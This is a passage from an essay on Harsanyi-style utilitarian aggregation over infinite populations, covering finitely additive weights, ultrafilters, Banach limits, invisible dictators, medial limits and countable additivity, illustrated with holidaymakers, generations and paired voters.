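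$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \frac{w_i}{i} = 0.$$

No term in this sum is negative, so every weight would be zero, and the coast would be worth nothing too.

The finitely additive weights that do fit assign 1 to the whole population and 0 to each individual. The people numbered $k$ and above each gain at most $1/k$ from the city, and the finitely many people before them have a total weight of 0. So the city is worth at most $1/k$ to society for every $k$, which means it is worth zero.

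Strict Pareto fails because everyone strictly prefers the city to the mountains, but society is indifferent. Society even prefers a one-in-a-billion chance of the coast, with the mountains otherwise, to the certainty of the city, although everyone numbered below a billion would rather have the city.

### Ultrafilters and Banach limits

The simplest weights of this kind give each group either all the weight (1) or none of it (0). The groups with weight 1 then form an ultrafilter. An ultrafilter is a family of groups that contains the whole population but not the empty group. If it contains a group, it contains every group that includes it, and if it contains two groups, it contains their overlap. For every group, it contains either that group or its complement, but not both.

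All the groups that include a given individual, say Ann, form an ultrafilter. This ultrafilter is called principal, and it puts all the weight on Ann. A non-principal ultrafilter contains no finite group, because if it did, one member of that group would have all the weight and the ultrafilter would be principal.

If all the gains in a profile lie between 0 and 1, we can find society's gain by repeatedly halving that interval. Either the people who gain less than ½ have weight 1, or the people who gain at least ½ do. We keep the half of the interval that contains the gains of the group with weight 1, halve it again, and continue. The intervals shrink to a single number, the limit of the profile along the ultrafilter, which is society's gain. If the ultrafilter is non-principal and the profile has an ordinary limit, society's gain equals that limit, because finite groups have weight 0. For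 the profile 1, 0, 1, 0, …, society's gain is 1 if the odd-numbered people have weight 1 and 0 if the even-numbered people do, and in either case the gains of the other half of the population have no effect.

A Banach limit gives the odd-numbered and even-numbered individuals equal weight. It is a positive linear rule that assigns a limit to every bounded sequence, gives 1, 1, 1, … the value 1, and gives a sequence the same value after its first term is dropped. Dropping the first term of 1, 0, 1, 0, … gives 0, 1, 0, 1, …, so these two sequences have the same value. They add up to 1, 1, 1, …, so each has the value ½. An ultrafilter limit gives each of them either 0 or 1, so it cannot be a Banach limit.

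We can still use an ultrafilter to build one. Replace the profile $g$ with its running averages,

$$\frac{g_1 + \dots + g_n}{n} \quad\text{for } n = 1, 2, 3, \dots,$$

and take the limit of these averages along a non-principal ultrafilter. If no gain or loss exceeds $M$, dropping the first entry of the profile changes the $n$th average by at most $2M/n$, which vanishes in the limit. The ultrafilter is needed because running averages can go up and down for ever. For such profiles, different Banach limits may give different answers.

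An infinite group can have zero weight under every Banach limit. One example is the group of generations whose numbers are squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). Shifting this group one generation later does not change its weight. Since the gaps between squares keep growing, any $k$ different shifted copies of the group overlap in only finitely many generations. The copies together weigh at most 1, so each weighs at most $1/k$, for every $k$.

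Eastaugh (2023), in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, explains that the standard axioms without the axiom of choice do not prove that a non-principal ultrafilter on the whole numbers exists. They therefore cannot prove that any explicit rule defines one. If only countably many groups need weights, we can assign them without such an ultrafilter. We can list the groups and go through them in order, each time keeping either the group or its complement, so that infinitely many people belong to everything kept so far. The groups kept have weight 1. For the holidaymakers we do not need even this construction, because the ordinary limit of the individual utilities already ranks all their lotteries.

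### Separating the two kinds of weight

Yosida and Hewitt (1952), in *Finitely additive measures*, proved that finitely additive weights split uniquely into a countably additive part and a purely finitely additive part. A part is purely finitely additive if the only nonnegative, countably additive weights that never exceed it are zero for every group.

If we can number the people 1, 2, 3, …, the split is easy to find. Let $w_i$ be the weight of person $i$. The countably additive part gives each group the sum of its members' weights, and the other part is whatever remains:

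$$m_c(A) = \sum_{i \in A} w_i, \qquad m_p(A) = m(A) - m_c(A).$$

If $m$ is non-negative, the remainder is too, because a group weighs at least as much as any finite number of its members. The remainder gives each individual zero. Countably additive weights that fit underneath it would also give each individual zero, and hence give every group zero, so the remainder is purely finitely additive. The linear rule becomes

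$$L(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} w_i g_i + \int g\,dm_p.$$

Changing the gains of finitely many people can affect the sum but never the integral. In the example of the fund for future generations, the sum has total weight 1 and the integral has total weight 2. In the holidaymakers example, the sum is zero.

In an uncountable population, every individual can have weight zero even if the weights are countably additive. This happens, for example, when the individuals are the points of the interval from 0 to 1 and a group's weight is its length. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* uses a population of this kind.

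### What Strict Pareto and Strong Pareto require

The holidaymakers can choose among too few profiles to show exactly what the stronger Pareto conditions require of the weights. McCarthy and colleagues describe a society with many more, in which an outcome is any infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, and person $i$'s utility is the $i$th number. Every bounded profile of gains and losses then occurs, up to scale. Suppose this society has a real-valued utility and satisfies Pareto indifference and Pareto preference. Its rule $L$ then has the form above, with non-negative weights, and its choices determine the weight of every group.

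Strict Pareto holds exactly when the countably additive part of the weights is not zero. If some person $j$ has positive weight and everyone gains, society gains at least $w_jg_j$, which is positive. If nobody has positive weight, suppose person $i$ gains $1/i$. Everyone is better off, but society's gain is zero, because it is at most $m(I)/k$ for every $k$, where $m(I)$ is the weight of the whole population.

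**Strong Pareto holds exactly when every individual has positive weight.** If person $j$ alone gains one unit, society gains $w_j$, so Strong Pareto requires $w_j > 0$. Conversely, suppose all the weights are positive. If nobody loses and person $j$ gains $g_j > 0$, society gains at least $w_jg_j > 0$.

Strict Pareto is therefore easy to satisfy. It is enough to give Ann a billionth of the total weight and distribute the rest by a Banach limit. Strict Pareto is even easier to satisfy when fewer profiles occur. If the holidaymakers could choose only between the coast and the mountains, every unanimous improvement would raise everyone's utility by the same amount, so weights that give everyone zero would satisfy it.

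Neither condition limits the purely finitely additive part. Let $B$ be a Banach limit and consider the rule

$$L(g) = \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\frac{g_i}{2^i} + \frac12 B(g).$$

Person $i$ has weight $1/2^{i+1}$, which is positive, so Strong Pareto holds. But half of the total weight is on the Banach limit and belongs to no individual. Suppose a policy takes one unit from each of the first thousand generations and gives each later generation 1.01 units. The losses count for almost ½ and the benefits for slightly more than 0.505, so society accepts the policy. If the benefits stop after a trillion generations, the Banach limit gives them no weight, and the geometric weights of such late generations are tiny. Society then rejects the policy, however late the benefits stop.

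The Pareto conditions allow this because each condition compares only two lotteries at a time. In a sequence of changes where the $k$th gives one unit to everyone after generation $k$, each generation gains from only finitely many changes, but every change is worth more than ½ to society. With countably additive weights, the value of the changes would shrink to zero as $k$ grows. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory*, describe countable additivity as a continuity property that only some monotone linear rules have. To obtain it here, we would have to add a condition on sequences of lotteries to the Pareto conditions.

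### Invisible dictators

Ultrafilters entered the theory of social choice through voting. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950 is about rules that turn every possible list of individual rankings of at least three options into a social ranking. Arrow required that society prefer $x$ to $y$ if everyone does (unanimity), and that society's ranking of $x$ and $y$ depend only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). With finitely many voters, any such rule has a dictator, a person whose strict preferences society always shares. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that with infinitely many voters, a rule can satisfy both conditions without a dictator. According to Eastaugh, Julian Blau apparently knew this by 1960 but never published his proof.

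*Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators* (Kirman and Sondermann, 1972) identified the structure behind both results. A group is decisive if society prefers one option to another whenever all the group's members do. Under Arrow's two conditions, the decisive groups form an ultrafilter. For example, suppose $A$ and $B$ are decisive and people rank three options as follows.

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
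|---|---|
| In both $A$ and $B$ | $x, y, z$ |
| In $A$ only | $z, x, y$ |
| In $B$ only | $y, z, x$ |
| In neither | $z, y, x$ |

Everyone in $A$ prefers $x$ to $y$, and everyone in $B$ prefers $y$ to $z$. Both groups are decisive, so society prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, and therefore $x$ to $z$. Only the people in both groups prefer $x$ to $z$, so they have prevailed against everyone else. By independence, they prevail whenever voters divide in this way over $x$ and $z$. Similar arguments extend this to every pair of options, so the overlap of two decisive groups is decisive.

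For any group of voters, either the group or its complement is decisive. We can therefore divide a finite electorate in two, keep the decisive part, and repeat until only one voter, the dictator, is left. In an infinite electorate, the process may never reach a single voter. If it never does, the ultrafilter is non-principal, and Kirman and Sondermann called it an invisible dictator. If we number the voters and sort them by the last three digits of their numbers, exactly one of the thousand classes is decisive and can overrule the other 999. Exactly one class can likewise overrule all the others if we sort voters by their last six or sixty digits.

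*Social Choice with Infinite Populations: Construction of a Rule and Impossibility Results* (1997) reaches a similar conclusion about a rule that takes the limit of individual preferences. In a finite population, the rule would select the last person's preference, making that person a dictator. An infinite population has no last person, but the rule is still a limit of dictatorial rules, and a group as small as we like can impose its wishes. The holidaymakers have such a rule, because their social utility is the limit of $u_1, u_2, u_3, \dots$, and each $u_i$ would be the social utility if person $i$ were a dictator.

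When the people are the points of an interval, an invisible dictator can be located near a particular person. Schervish and colleagues use finitely additive probabilities that give probability 1 to every open interval $(\tfrac12 - \epsilon, \tfrac12)$. As weights on people, these put all the weight on those just below ½ and none on person ½. *Weak ergodic theorem for Markov chains without invariant countably additive measures* (2018) notes that near a single point there are $2^{\mathfrak{c}}$ different purely finitely additive measures that take only the values 0 and 1, where $\mathfrak{c}$ is the number of points in the interval. There are therefore more possible invisible dictators near any one person than there are people.

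Harsanyi's setting does not force society to have an invisible dictator. Arrow's rule must handle every possible list of rankings and may not use the strength of preferences, whereas Harsanyi's theorem takes one fixed list of utility functions, and the sizes of gains and losses matter. Under a Banach limit, the odd-numbered and even-numbered people each have weight ½. If the odd-numbered people gain two units each and the others lose one each, society gains ½. If the odd-numbered people gain one unit each and the others lose two each, society loses ½, so neither group is decisive.

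The two settings also differ on unanimity. An ultrafilter applied to rankings respects it, so Arrow's rule would rank the city above the mountains, as all the holidaymakers do. But the ultrafilter limit of their utilities makes society indifferent between the two. Applying the ultrafilter to their rankings of lotteries would restore the strict preference but violate the continuity axiom. If a lottery gives the coast with any positive probability $p$ and the mountains otherwise, all but finitely many people prefer it to the city. Society would then rank the city above the mountains but below every such lottery, however small $p$ is, and no real-valued utility function can represent that ranking.

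Neither Fishburn's proof nor those of Kirman and Sondermann produced an example of a rule. Mihara's *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators* gives a concrete one for countably many voters. An idealised computer could work out which of two options society prefers from a description of how the voters rank them, if it could consult an "oracle" for certain questions that no ordinary program can answer.

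### Lotteries without an expected social utility

With infinitely many outcomes, weights that give everyone zero can also make society's expected utility undefined. Let each outcome be a number $t$ between 0 and 1, written in binary, and let person $i$'s utility be the $i$th digit of $t$. Let society's utility for $t$ be the limit of the digits along a non-principal ultrafilter, so it is 1 if the people with digit 1 have all the weight, and 0 otherwise.

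If $t$ is drawn uniformly at random, each digit is an independent fair coin toss, so everyone has expected utility ½. Society's expected utility should be the probability of the event $E$ that society's utility is 1. But $E$ has no probability, for the following reason.

Replacing every 0 with 1 and every 1 with 0 gives another equally random number. It also swaps the people with digit 1 and those with digit 0, so exactly one of the two numbers belongs to $E$. (Numbers with two binary expansions are exceptions, but they have probability zero.) If $E$ had a probability, that probability would therefore be ½. But changing finitely many digits never moves a number into or out of $E$, since finite groups have no weight. By Kolmogorov's zero–one law, an event that does not depend on any finite number of independent coin tosses has probability 0 or 1, if it has one at all, so $E$ has no probability.

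Society can still rank the lottery. Everyone's expected utility is ½, so the linear rule gives the lottery the value ½. This value comes from averaging over outcomes for each person and then combining people's averages. Society's utility for a lottery is usually also the average of its utilities for the outcomes, but here, if we first combine people's utilities for each outcome, we cannot take that average. Schervish and colleagues warn that the order of two averages matters more for finitely additive expectations than for countably additive ones.

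A Banach limit built from running averages works for this lottery. By the strong law of large numbers, half the digits of almost every $t$ are 1, so society's utility is ½ with probability 1. But *Ultrafilter limits of asymptotic density are not universally measurable* (2018) proves that every such rule fails for some lottery. Suppose, for example, that for each $k$ a separate coin toss decides the whole block of digits from position $5^k$ up to the next power of five. Everyone still has expected utility ½. By the end of each block, the last toss has determined about four fifths of all the digits so far, so the running average there is either at least about 0.8 or at most about 0.2. If the ultrafilter gives weight 1 to the set of block ends, society's utility is above ½ exactly when the blocks with digit 1 form a group of weight 1, which is the original problem with blocks in place of digits.

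Some weights that give everyone zero avoid the problem, but whether they exist depends on the axioms of set theory. A medial limit is such a rule that is measurable under every probability distribution over outcomes. According to *The Filter Dichotomy and medial limits* (2010), Christensen and Mokobodzki independently showed that medial limits exist if the Continuum Hypothesis is true. This hypothesis says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, and the standard axioms neither prove nor refute it. *Measurable Hall's theorem for actions of abelian groups* (2019) explains that, under the same hypothesis, some medial limits are also shift-invariant, so some Banach limits avoid the problem. Weaker assumptions are also enough, but the standard axioms alone are not, because they are consistent with there being no medial limits.

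With a medial limit, society's expected utility equals the medial limit of the individual expected utilities, so the order of averaging no longer matters. *Superreplication under Model Uncertainty in Discrete Time* (2013), which uses medial limits in mathematical finance, assumes that they exist and states that there is little reason not to accept the Continuum Hypothesis along with the axiom of choice. For panels of infinitely many experts, Herzberg's *Aggregating infinitely many probability measures* (2014) refers to the "delicate set-theoretic status" of rules based on integrals and constructs other kinds of rules instead.

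A society that only compares lotteries over finitely many outcomes can ignore all this, since its expected utility is then a finite sum.

### Is zero weight objectionable?

Giving each person zero weight does not by itself make society ignore unanimous gains. Economists accept zero weight for each citizen when they model a large country as a continuum, and in that model society gains if everyone gains. Let $A_k$ be the group of people who gain more than $1/k$. As $k$ grows, these groups expand to include the whole population. If the weights are countably additive, at least one of the groups must have positive weight, so its members' gains raise social welfare. The weights in the holidaymakers example are not countably additive. When the holidaymakers move from the mountains to the city, $A_k$ contains only the people numbered below $k$. Each $A_k$ has weight zero, although together these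 groups make up the whole population, which has weight 1.

In a countable population, purely finitely additive weights make society ignore individuals. Society is indifferent between saving a person's life and letting that person die if nobody else is affected, and it is equally indifferent to the fate of a million people. If all our actions affect only finitely many people, such a society has no reason to prefer one action to another. Some infinite groups still count, but this doesn't help someone whose problem isn't shared by such a group.

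One possible reply is that positive weights also give most people very little influence. In a countable population the weights must have a finite sum, so they cannot all be equal, and all but finitely many are smaller than any given positive number. Under the rule that is half geometric and half Banach limit, one unit for person 1 outweighs $10^{29}$ units for person 100. Someone who thinks that all generations matter equally may find it fairer to give everyone zero. But in the rescue case nobody else's interests are at stake, so any positive weight, however small, is enough to make society save the person.

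The failure of unanimity is harder to assess. Harsanyi's framework has no way to compare one person's benefit with another's, so we cannot justify ignoring the city's benefit on the grounds that it shrinks towards zero as we go down the list of people. If we multiply person $i$'s utility by $i$, the city is worth 1 to everyone and the coast is worth $i$, and nothing shrinks. But on any choice of scales, for any positive probability $p$, all but finitely many people would give up the city for a lottery that gives the coast with probability $p$ and the mountains otherwise.

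This fact creates a dilemma for any society with a real-valued utility. If society gives the city some positive utility $\epsilon$, as unanimity seems to demand, then it prefers the city to a lottery with probability $\epsilon/2$ of the coast, although only finitely many people agree and infinitely many disagree. If it gives the city zero, it never overrules all but finitely many people, but it is indifferent to a benefit that everybody wants.

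Utilitarians may not be greatly troubled when a finite group prevails against an infinite one, since they already accept that one person's large loss can outweigh small gains to any finite number of others. Indifference to a unanimous preference is harder to defend, because in the choice between the city and the mountains nobody has the opposite preference.

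## When ordinary weights exist

If a society's weights are countably additive and not all zero, a benefit to everybody always makes an outcome better for society, so the holidaymakers' indifference between the city and the mountains cannot arise. The Pareto conditions do not guarantee such weights, but we can get them by restricting the population, restricting the outcomes, or adding a condition on infinite sequences of lotteries.

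### People on an interval

Zhou obtained an integral representation under regularity conditions, and *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* restates it for people who are the points of the interval from 0 to 1. There are finitely many policies, utilities vary continuously along the interval, and everyone strictly prefers one of two particular lotteries to the other. A planner who is not indifferent between all lotteries then satisfies Pareto preference exactly when

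$$W(x) = \kappa\int_0^1 u_i(x)\,d\lambda(i) + b,$$

where $\kappa$ is positive and $\lambda$ is a countably additive probability measure on the interval.

The two lotteries provide the common improvement needed to extend the linear rule. The weights are countably additive because the interval is compact. Suppose a sequence of continuous gain profiles never increases for anyone and shrinks to zero for each person. For any $\epsilon > 0$, the people who still gain at least $\epsilon$ from the $k$th profile form a closed set. These sets shrink as $k$ grows, and nobody belongs to all of them. In a compact space, nested closed sets have a common point unless one of them is empty. So from some $k$ onwards nobody gains as much as $\epsilon$, and society's gain is at most $\epsilon$ times the total weight. Society's gain therefore shrinks to zero. By the Riesz representation theorem, every non-negative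 linear rule on the continuous profiles of such a space is an integral with countably additive weights.

The theorem still allows the strange weights of the previous section, but ordinary weights can replace them without changing how society ranks lotteries. For example, finitely additive weights can put everything on the people just below ½ and nothing on person ½. In a continuous profile, the gains of people just below ½ approach person ½'s gain, so the integral equals person ½'s gain exactly. We can therefore replace the invisible dictator with an ordinary one by giving person ½ all the weight, and society ranks every lottery as before.

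The continuity assumption requires people to have positions, and people in nearby positions to have nearly the same utilities. This is natural if a person's position is an income or a taste parameter, but less so for a list of strangers. It also restricts our choice of scales, because changing one person's unit and nobody else's would break the continuity.

If every stretch of the interval has positive weight, Strong Pareto holds even when each individual has weight zero. Anyone who gains has neighbours who gain too, and together they have positive weight. But in a countable population where every bounded profile can occur, Strong Pareto requires each individual to have positive weight.

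### Whose average is it?

An economist who evaluates a policy typically estimates how preferences are distributed in the population and then averages utilities over that distribution, $\mu$. Harsanyi's theorem does not by itself justify this, because it yields some measure $\lambda$ that, according to *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, may be completely unrelated to $\mu$. For example, if the population is spread evenly over the interval, a planner can satisfy Pareto preference by adopting the utility function of person 0.3, or by giving half of the weight to a tenth of the population.

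If $\lambda$ and $\mu$ give zero weight to the same groups, we can remove the mismatch by multiplying each person's utility by a suitable factor and then averaging with $\mu$. This is the continuous version of choosing scales on which all weights are 1. Rescaling fails for the planner who follows person 0.3, because $\lambda$ gives all the weight to that person, who, like every individual, has zero weight under $\mu$.

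Rescaling also shows that the average means little by itself. The paper describes two equally large groups choosing between options $a$ and $b$, where everyone assigns $b$ utility 0. In the first group, 90% assign $a$ utility 1 and the rest assign it −1. In the second, 30% assign it 1 and 70% assign it −1. The group averages are 0.8 and −0.4, so a planner who adds them gets 0.4 and chooses $a$. Tripling all the utilities in the second group changes nobody's preferences, but the sum becomes $0.8 - 1.2 = -0.4$ and the planner chooses $b$. The paper proposes averaging choices instead of utilities. The planner then picks $a$ with probability 0.6, the average of 90% and 30%, whatever scales we use.

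According to a footnote in the paper, a version of the theorem holds without the two lotteries, and even without a topology on the set of people, but this version is further from the average that economists compute.

### The limit individual

If we place person $i$ of a numbered population at the point $1/i$, the population is not compact, because the points approach 0 and nobody is there. We can make it compact by adding an individual at 0 whose utility for each outcome is the limit of person $i$'s utility as $i$ grows.

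In the holidaymakers example, this limit individual assigns utility 1 to the coast and 0 to both the city and the mountains, as society does. So the integral theorem applies to the enlarged population, and its countably additive weights assign everything to the limit individual, who is not one of the actual holidaymakers.

Adding the limit individual doesn't affect Pareto preference. If everyone finds $x$ at least as good as $y$, so does the limit individual, because limits preserve weak inequalities. But adding the limit individual can remove violations of Strict Pareto. All the real holidaymakers strictly prefer the city to the mountains, but the limit individual is indifferent, so the enlarged population is no longer unanimous and society no longer violates the condition. I don't think this should reassure anyone, because the violation disappears only if we count the indifference of a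 fictitious person.

The fund for future generations works in the same way. Its rule is a weighted sum plus the term $2g_\infty$, where $g_\infty$ is the gain that all sufficiently late generations share. If we add a generation at infinity that receives $g_\infty$, the rule becomes an ordinary weighted sum in which that generation has weight 2 and every other generation has weight at most ½.

We can also put weights on utility functions instead of people. Suppose that everyone's utility lies between 0 and 1 and that there is a common improvement on these scales. The set of everyone's utility functions, together with all their limits, is then compact, however many people and outcomes there are. Under Pareto preference, society's utility is the average of these functions under some countably additive probability distribution, up to scale and a constant. We need not arrange people on a line,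 because there is already a natural notion of closeness between utility functions. Two people with the same utility function share a single weight, but only their combined weight affects society's choices anyway. The distribution may still put weight on functions that nobody has, as it does for the holidaymakers.

The most thorough version of the construction adds one limit individual for every non-principal ultrafilter on the population, which makes every bounded profile continuous. Any finitely additive weights on the original population then correspond to countably additive weights on the enlarged one. The new members are the invisible dictators of the previous section. Making a population compact therefore gives the limit individuals the weight that belonged to no individual before, and whether this helps depends on whether they are real. They are real when the population is the interval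 from 0 to 1, because the interval contains its endpoints. If a planner replaces Ann with all the people she might be, the limit of a sequence of possible Anns may well be another possible Ann. But an endless sequence of generations has no last generation to receive the weight.

Nascimento expects that extending his theorem about approximate Pareto conditions to infinite populations would also require compactness. His proof uses the weighted sum nearest to society's utility, which may not exist without compactness.

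### Finitely many outcomes

With finitely many outcomes, Pareto indifference and Strong Pareto together guarantee that ordinary weights exist for a population of any size, even without a topology or a common improvement. Pareto preference is too weak to guarantee this, as we saw in the three holidays example.

Suppose there are $n + 1$ outcomes. We can describe a move from one lottery to another by the list $d$ of changes in the outcomes' probabilities. The entries of $d$ add up to zero, so only $n$ of them are free, and every list that adds up to zero is a multiple of some possible move. Person $i$'s gain from the move is $u_i \cdot d$, and society's is $W \cdot d$. Let $K$ be the set of all finite sums of individual utility functions with non-negative weights, ignoring additive constants.

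Suppose that $W$ is not in $K$. Since $K$ is convex and we are working in finitely many dimensions, a hyperplane separates the two. In other words, there is a move $d$ with

$$W\cdot d \;\le\; 0 \;\le\; u_i\cdot d \quad\text{for every person } i,$$

and we can choose it so that at least one of these inequalities is strict. If somebody's gain is positive, then nobody loses and somebody gains, so Strong Pareto requires $W \cdot d > 0$, which is false. If nobody's gain is positive, then everyone is indifferent and society loses, which violates Pareto indifference. So $W$ is in $K$ after all, and society's utility is a non-negative sum over finitely many people, plus a constant. By Carathéodory's theorem, we never need more than $n$ of them.

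For the holidaymakers' original society, the separating move is from the mountains to the city. Everyone gains from this move, but society is indifferent to it. This violates Strong Pareto but is consistent with Pareto preference.

If the population is countable, we can also make every weight positive. The separation argument also rules out $W$ being on the edge of $K$, so $W$ lies in the interior of $K$ (relative to the space that the utility functions span). We choose positive numbers $c_1, c_2, \dots$ that shrink fast enough for the sum $s = c_1u_1 + c_2u_2 + \dots$ to converge. For a small enough $\epsilon > 0$, $W - \epsilon s$ is still in $K$, so it is a finite sum with non-negative weights. Adding $\epsilon s$ back gives each person a positive weight. This is impossible in an uncountable population, because uncountably many positive weights have an infinite total.

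Suppose the holidaymakers' society gives the city utility ½ instead of 0 and keeps the coast at 1 and the mountains at 0. It then satisfies Strong Pareto, and we can describe it in several ways.

| Who counts | Weights |
|---|---|
| One person | Person 2 has weight 1 |
| Two people | Person 1 has ¼ and person 3 has ¾ |
| Everyone | Person $i$ has $1/2^{i+1}$; persons 3 and 4 have about 0.341 and 0.159 on top of that |

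According to the first row, person 2 is a dictator. Strong Pareto still holds because person 2's preferences lie between those of persons 1 and 3, so any move that helps somebody and harms nobody also helps person 2. The same is true for any value of the city strictly between 0 and 1. At 0, society is on the boundary of $K$ but not in it, and no ordinary weights exist.

When there are few outcomes, it is easy to find positive weights for everyone, but we can infer little from them about who has influence. With $n + 1$ outcomes, at most $n$ people can have independent prospects. So in an infinite population, all but at most $n$ people must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is indifferent between them.

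The weights also depend on the menu. Suppose the fund for future generations can do nothing, help any one of the first thousand generations, or help everyone. Helping everyone is worth 3, and the first thousand generations have a combined weight just below 1. The remaining weight, slightly more than 2, can go to generation 1,001, since no option yet affects that generation differently from later ones. If the fund can also help generation 1,001 alone, at a value of $1/2^{1001}$, most of that weight has to move to a later generation. This can be repeated forever, so every finite menu has weights that work, but no single assignment works for all of them.

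If society only roughly satisfies Strong Pareto, it also matters for small groups whether every option is a mixture of finitely many options. Nascimento allows society to depart from a unanimous judgement by less than a fixed amount $\epsilon$. If every option is such a mixture, society's utility is within $\epsilon/2$ of a sum in which everyone has positive weight. He gives an example with one person, where the options form a quarter of a disc and no positive weight gives an approximation within $\epsilon/2$. Because the edge is curved, some options benefit the person slightly but worsen the approximation by an amount that shrinks much faster than the benefit.

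### A continuity condition

The third approach leaves the population and the outcomes as they are and adds a continuity condition on society's utility. Suppose that each lottery in the sequence $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$ is no better for anyone than the one before it, and that each person's utility converges to their utility for $y$. Then society's utility must converge to $W(y)$.

In terms of gain profiles, the condition is that if each person's gain, taken separately, shrinks to zero, then society's gain does too. This does not follow from the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom, which concerns mixtures of three lotteries, not infinite sequences.

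If all bounded profiles can occur, as in the society where an outcome is any list of numbers between 0 and 1, the condition is equivalent to countable additivity. To see that it implies countable additivity, let $A_1, A_2, \dots$ be groups with no members in common, and let $A$ be the group of all their members. Let $R_k$ be what is left of $A$ after we remove the first $k$ groups. Each member of $A$ belongs to one of the groups and so eventually drops out of $R_k$. The profile that gives one unit to each member of $R_k$ therefore shrinks to zero person by person, and by the condition so does the weight $m(R_k)$. Since

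$$m(A) = m(A_1) + \dots + m(A_k) + m(R_k),$$

the weight of $A$ is the infinite sum of the weights of the groups.

For the converse, take a numbered population with weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$ whose sum is the weight of the whole population. Let $g^{(1)}, g^{(2)}, \dots$ be profiles that shrink to zero for each person and in which no gain or loss exceeds $M$. Choose $N$ so large that everyone after person $N$ has a combined weight below $\epsilon$. Then

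$$|L(g^{(k)})| \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,|g^{(k)}_i| + M\epsilon.$$

The sum has finitely many terms, so it tends to 0 as $k$ grows, and we can make $\epsilon$ as small as we like. The dominated convergence theorem gives the same result for uncountable populations. Without the bound $M$, the conclusion can fail even for ordinary weights. For example, if generation $k$ has weight $1/2^k$ and the $k$th change gives it $2^k$ units, each generation gains from just one change, but every change is worth 1 to society.

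Mathematicians often introduce conditions like this as regularity assumptions. The corresponding axiom in the theory of comparative likelihood is called monotone continuity. McCarthy and colleagues do not assume it, and remark that there is then less reason to require countable additivity.

The condition is merely technical for some populations but not for others. On the interval from 0 to 1, it implies that the combined weight of the people strictly between 0 and $1/k$ vanishes as $k$ grows. Few would object, since these people are also a vanishing share of the population. For an endless sequence of generations, it implies that the combined weight of all generations after generation $k$ vanishes as $k$ grows, even though there are as many generations after the millionth as after the first. If the first generation has positive weight, then for some $k$, giving one unit to the first generation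 is worth more than giving one unit to every generation after $k$. This is a controversial moral judgement about the distant future.

I think the condition needs a separate moral argument when the individuals are generations. It has some appeal because, in the sequence of changes where the $k$th helps everyone after generation $k$, a society that would make the same fixed sacrifice for every change would be making it for benefits that each generation eventually stops receiving. But society has to choose whether to make one particular change, and each change benefits infinitely many generations. That each generation stops benefiting at some point in the sequence doesn't make any single change less valuable.

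### Pooling infinitely many opinions

The same choice between two kinds of weight arises when a panel of experts pools its probabilities. Suppose there are infinitely many experts, and expert $i$ is certain that a hidden whole number is $i$. Each expert's probabilities are countably additive. If we average them with weights that give every individual expert zero, the panel assigns every number probability zero, although it is certain that there is a number. If the weights are a Banach limit, the panel gives the even numbers probability ½. The result is de Finetti's fair lottery over the whole numbers, which no individual expert believes in. Countably additive weights cannot produce this lottery, because the panel then gives the number $i$ the weight of expert $i$, and some expert has positive weight.

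A theory of infinite panels therefore either restricts the weights or allows probabilities that are only finitely additive. Herzberg does the latter, extending McConway's 1981 theory of opinion pooling to infinite lists of finitely additive probability measures. He proves that, even for infinite electorates, there are suitable pooling rules that satisfy at least a weak form of anonymity and are not oligarchic. His work also covers a single person who cannot choose among infinitely many probability measures and wants to act on an average of them. He argues against deriving the pooled probabilities from an aggregate of the experts' expected-utility preferences, citing negative results about aggregating preferences and judgements.

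According to McCarthy and colleagues, Michael Nielsen's *On linear aggregation of infinitely many finitely additive probability measures* (2019) gives further results on linear pooling for infinite populations. One of them uses counterparts of Pareto indifference and Pareto preference, so the parallel with Harsanyi's theorem is close. In both settings these conditions lead to a linear rule, but neither condition makes the weights countably additive.

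### Pairs that agree and a society that does not

The continuity condition may seem too abstract to settle anything, but a more concrete argument for countable additivity starts from agreement among groups. Suppose we divide a population into pairs, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and consider a change with the following effects.

| | Weight of each person | Combined weight | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
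| First member of pair $k$ | $1/2^{k+1}$ | ½ | 1 |
| Second member of pair $k$ | 0 | ½ | −2 |

Such weights exist, since we can spread the second members' ½ by a Banach limit. Now let each pair evaluate the change with society's own weights. Pair $k$ arrives at $1/2^{k+1}$, which is positive, so every pair approves. Society arrives at

$$\tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac12\cdot(-2) = -\tfrac12.$$

This is impossible with countably additive weights, because society's gain from a bounded profile is then the sum of the pairs' gains, and a sum of positive numbers is positive.

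The example also works when every individual has positive weight, as under the previous section's half-geometric, half-Anach-limit rule, which satisfies Strong Pareto. Suppose we pair person 1 with person 2, person 3 with person 4, and so on, so that the first member of each pair has twice the weight of the second. If the first members each gain 1 and the second members each lose 1.9, the weighted total for every pair is positive. But the Banach limit gives the two halves of the population equal weight, and society's total is about −0.21.

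Probability theorists call this a failure of conglomerability. If we treat the weights in the table as probabilities and pick a person at random, the person is the first member of their pair with probability ½. But given that the person belongs to pair $k$, the probability is 1, for every $k$. Easwaran cites a 1984 theorem that conglomerability holds for all countable partitions exactly when the probabilities are countably additive.

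There is also a betting version, in which someone who believes in de Finetti's lottery gives each number probability zero. For every number $n$, a bookmaker offers this person $1/3^n$ units for a promise to pay one unit if $n$ is drawn. Each offer looks strictly favourable, but someone who accepts them all receives ½ and must pay out 1 whichever number is drawn, for a certain loss of ½.

De Finetti's followers have several replies that also apply to weights on people. The first is that society and the pairs disagree only when a change affects infinitely many pairs. If it affects only finitely many, society approves too. Anyone who insists that infinitely many approvals must add up to an approval is assuming countable additivity, which is the point in dispute.

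The pairing may also mislead us. The second members have half of society's weight and lose twice what the others gain. If we count them as one group, they object with a score of −1, so the groups are not unanimous. Dividing them among infinitely many pairs leaves each of them with no influence. Someone who makes this argument can defend society's verdict, but has to concede that the pairs' verdicts are bad, and society shares those verdicts whenever only one pair is affected. In that case, society would let the second member of the pair lose a million units so that the first could gain one.

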